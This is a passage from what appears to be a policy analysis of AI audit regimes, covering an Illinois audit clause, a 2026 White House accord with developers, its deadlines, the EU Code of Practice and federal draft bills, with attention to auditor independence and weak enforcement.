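Past mandates suggest that demand brings in auditors quickly, but with whatever skills and incentives they already have. When the EU required audits of large platforms, auditors appeared in time for the first reports, but most were accounting firms that examined documents well but struggled with recommender systems. Gujarat had plenty of pollution auditors, but many filed false reports.

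Illinois should therefore worry less about finding enough audit firms than about telling good ones from bad. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialities, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They model the non-profit on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets. The government would approve the non-profit's standards. The Illinois audit clause creates neither the programme nor the non-profit, and California's registry may not open until 2029. As a first step, Illinois could publish each auditor's qualifications beside the redacted report, which would need no new institution.

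### The White House accord and its deadlines

While Illinois prepares for 2028, developers have made a voluntary commitment with a much earlier date. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump has adopted for AI. It has four layers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

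1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

This design is sensible because each layer can catch failures in the one before, and findings reach people who can act on them. But the accord creates no legal requirement. Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

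The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An evaluator could accept a narrow scope, give a favourable report on controls it had helped to design, and still satisfy the commitment's wording. The auditor who wrote for Federal News Network also wants rules for the people who do these assessments. Both have a commercial interest in such rules, but they describe the gap accurately.

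The word "evaluator" widens the choice further. A team that tests a model for dangerous abilities is an evaluator, but it may never examine the controls that the third layer covers. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, according to Curi. The labs would have the expertise, but competitors have reasons to exaggerate each other's faults and to copy what they see.

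In early December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments, with SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to monitor safety, appoint an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
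| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for the controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor who signs a contract in December can't yet know what the controls must achieve, and the company may write the criteria after choosing who will apply them. The contract should at least let the auditor reject a standard that is too vague to test. The companies set no date for finishing the audits, so signing a contract on 31 December would fulfil the pledge even if no report followed.

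Anthropic appears to be the only one of the six to have named outside evaluators by early December: METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Its October announcement mentions the accord's pledge but doesn't assign the whole third layer to any one of them. Any other business Accenture does with Anthropic is relevant to how readers judge its findings. Anthropic's own test of independence excludes evaluators who hold its equity.

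Common standards may come from the developers themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). These companies know the technology better than any legislature, and shared criteria would make audits of their models comparable. But companies that write the standard can make sure they pass it. Outside members with a veto over the thresholds would reduce that risk.

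### Europe's code and the federal drafts

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is also voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Developers who sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risk. They may skip this if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. Unlike the Illinois clause, the second exception addresses Bramwell's objection, but a developer that doesn't want to be tested has little reason to search hard. The code's evaluators mainly test models, whereas the Illinois auditor must assess the company's internal controls.

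Two federal drafts would go further than Illinois. Under *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft from June, licensed verification organisations would check compliance and also judge whether a developer's framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. An auditor could then object to a threshold that is too high, which the Illinois clause doesn't require. Auditors would also need to know enough to defend a better threshold.

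The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Developers would no longer choose who examines them, but the evaluators would need protection from political pressure. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so the Illinois audit duty would begin first even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027.
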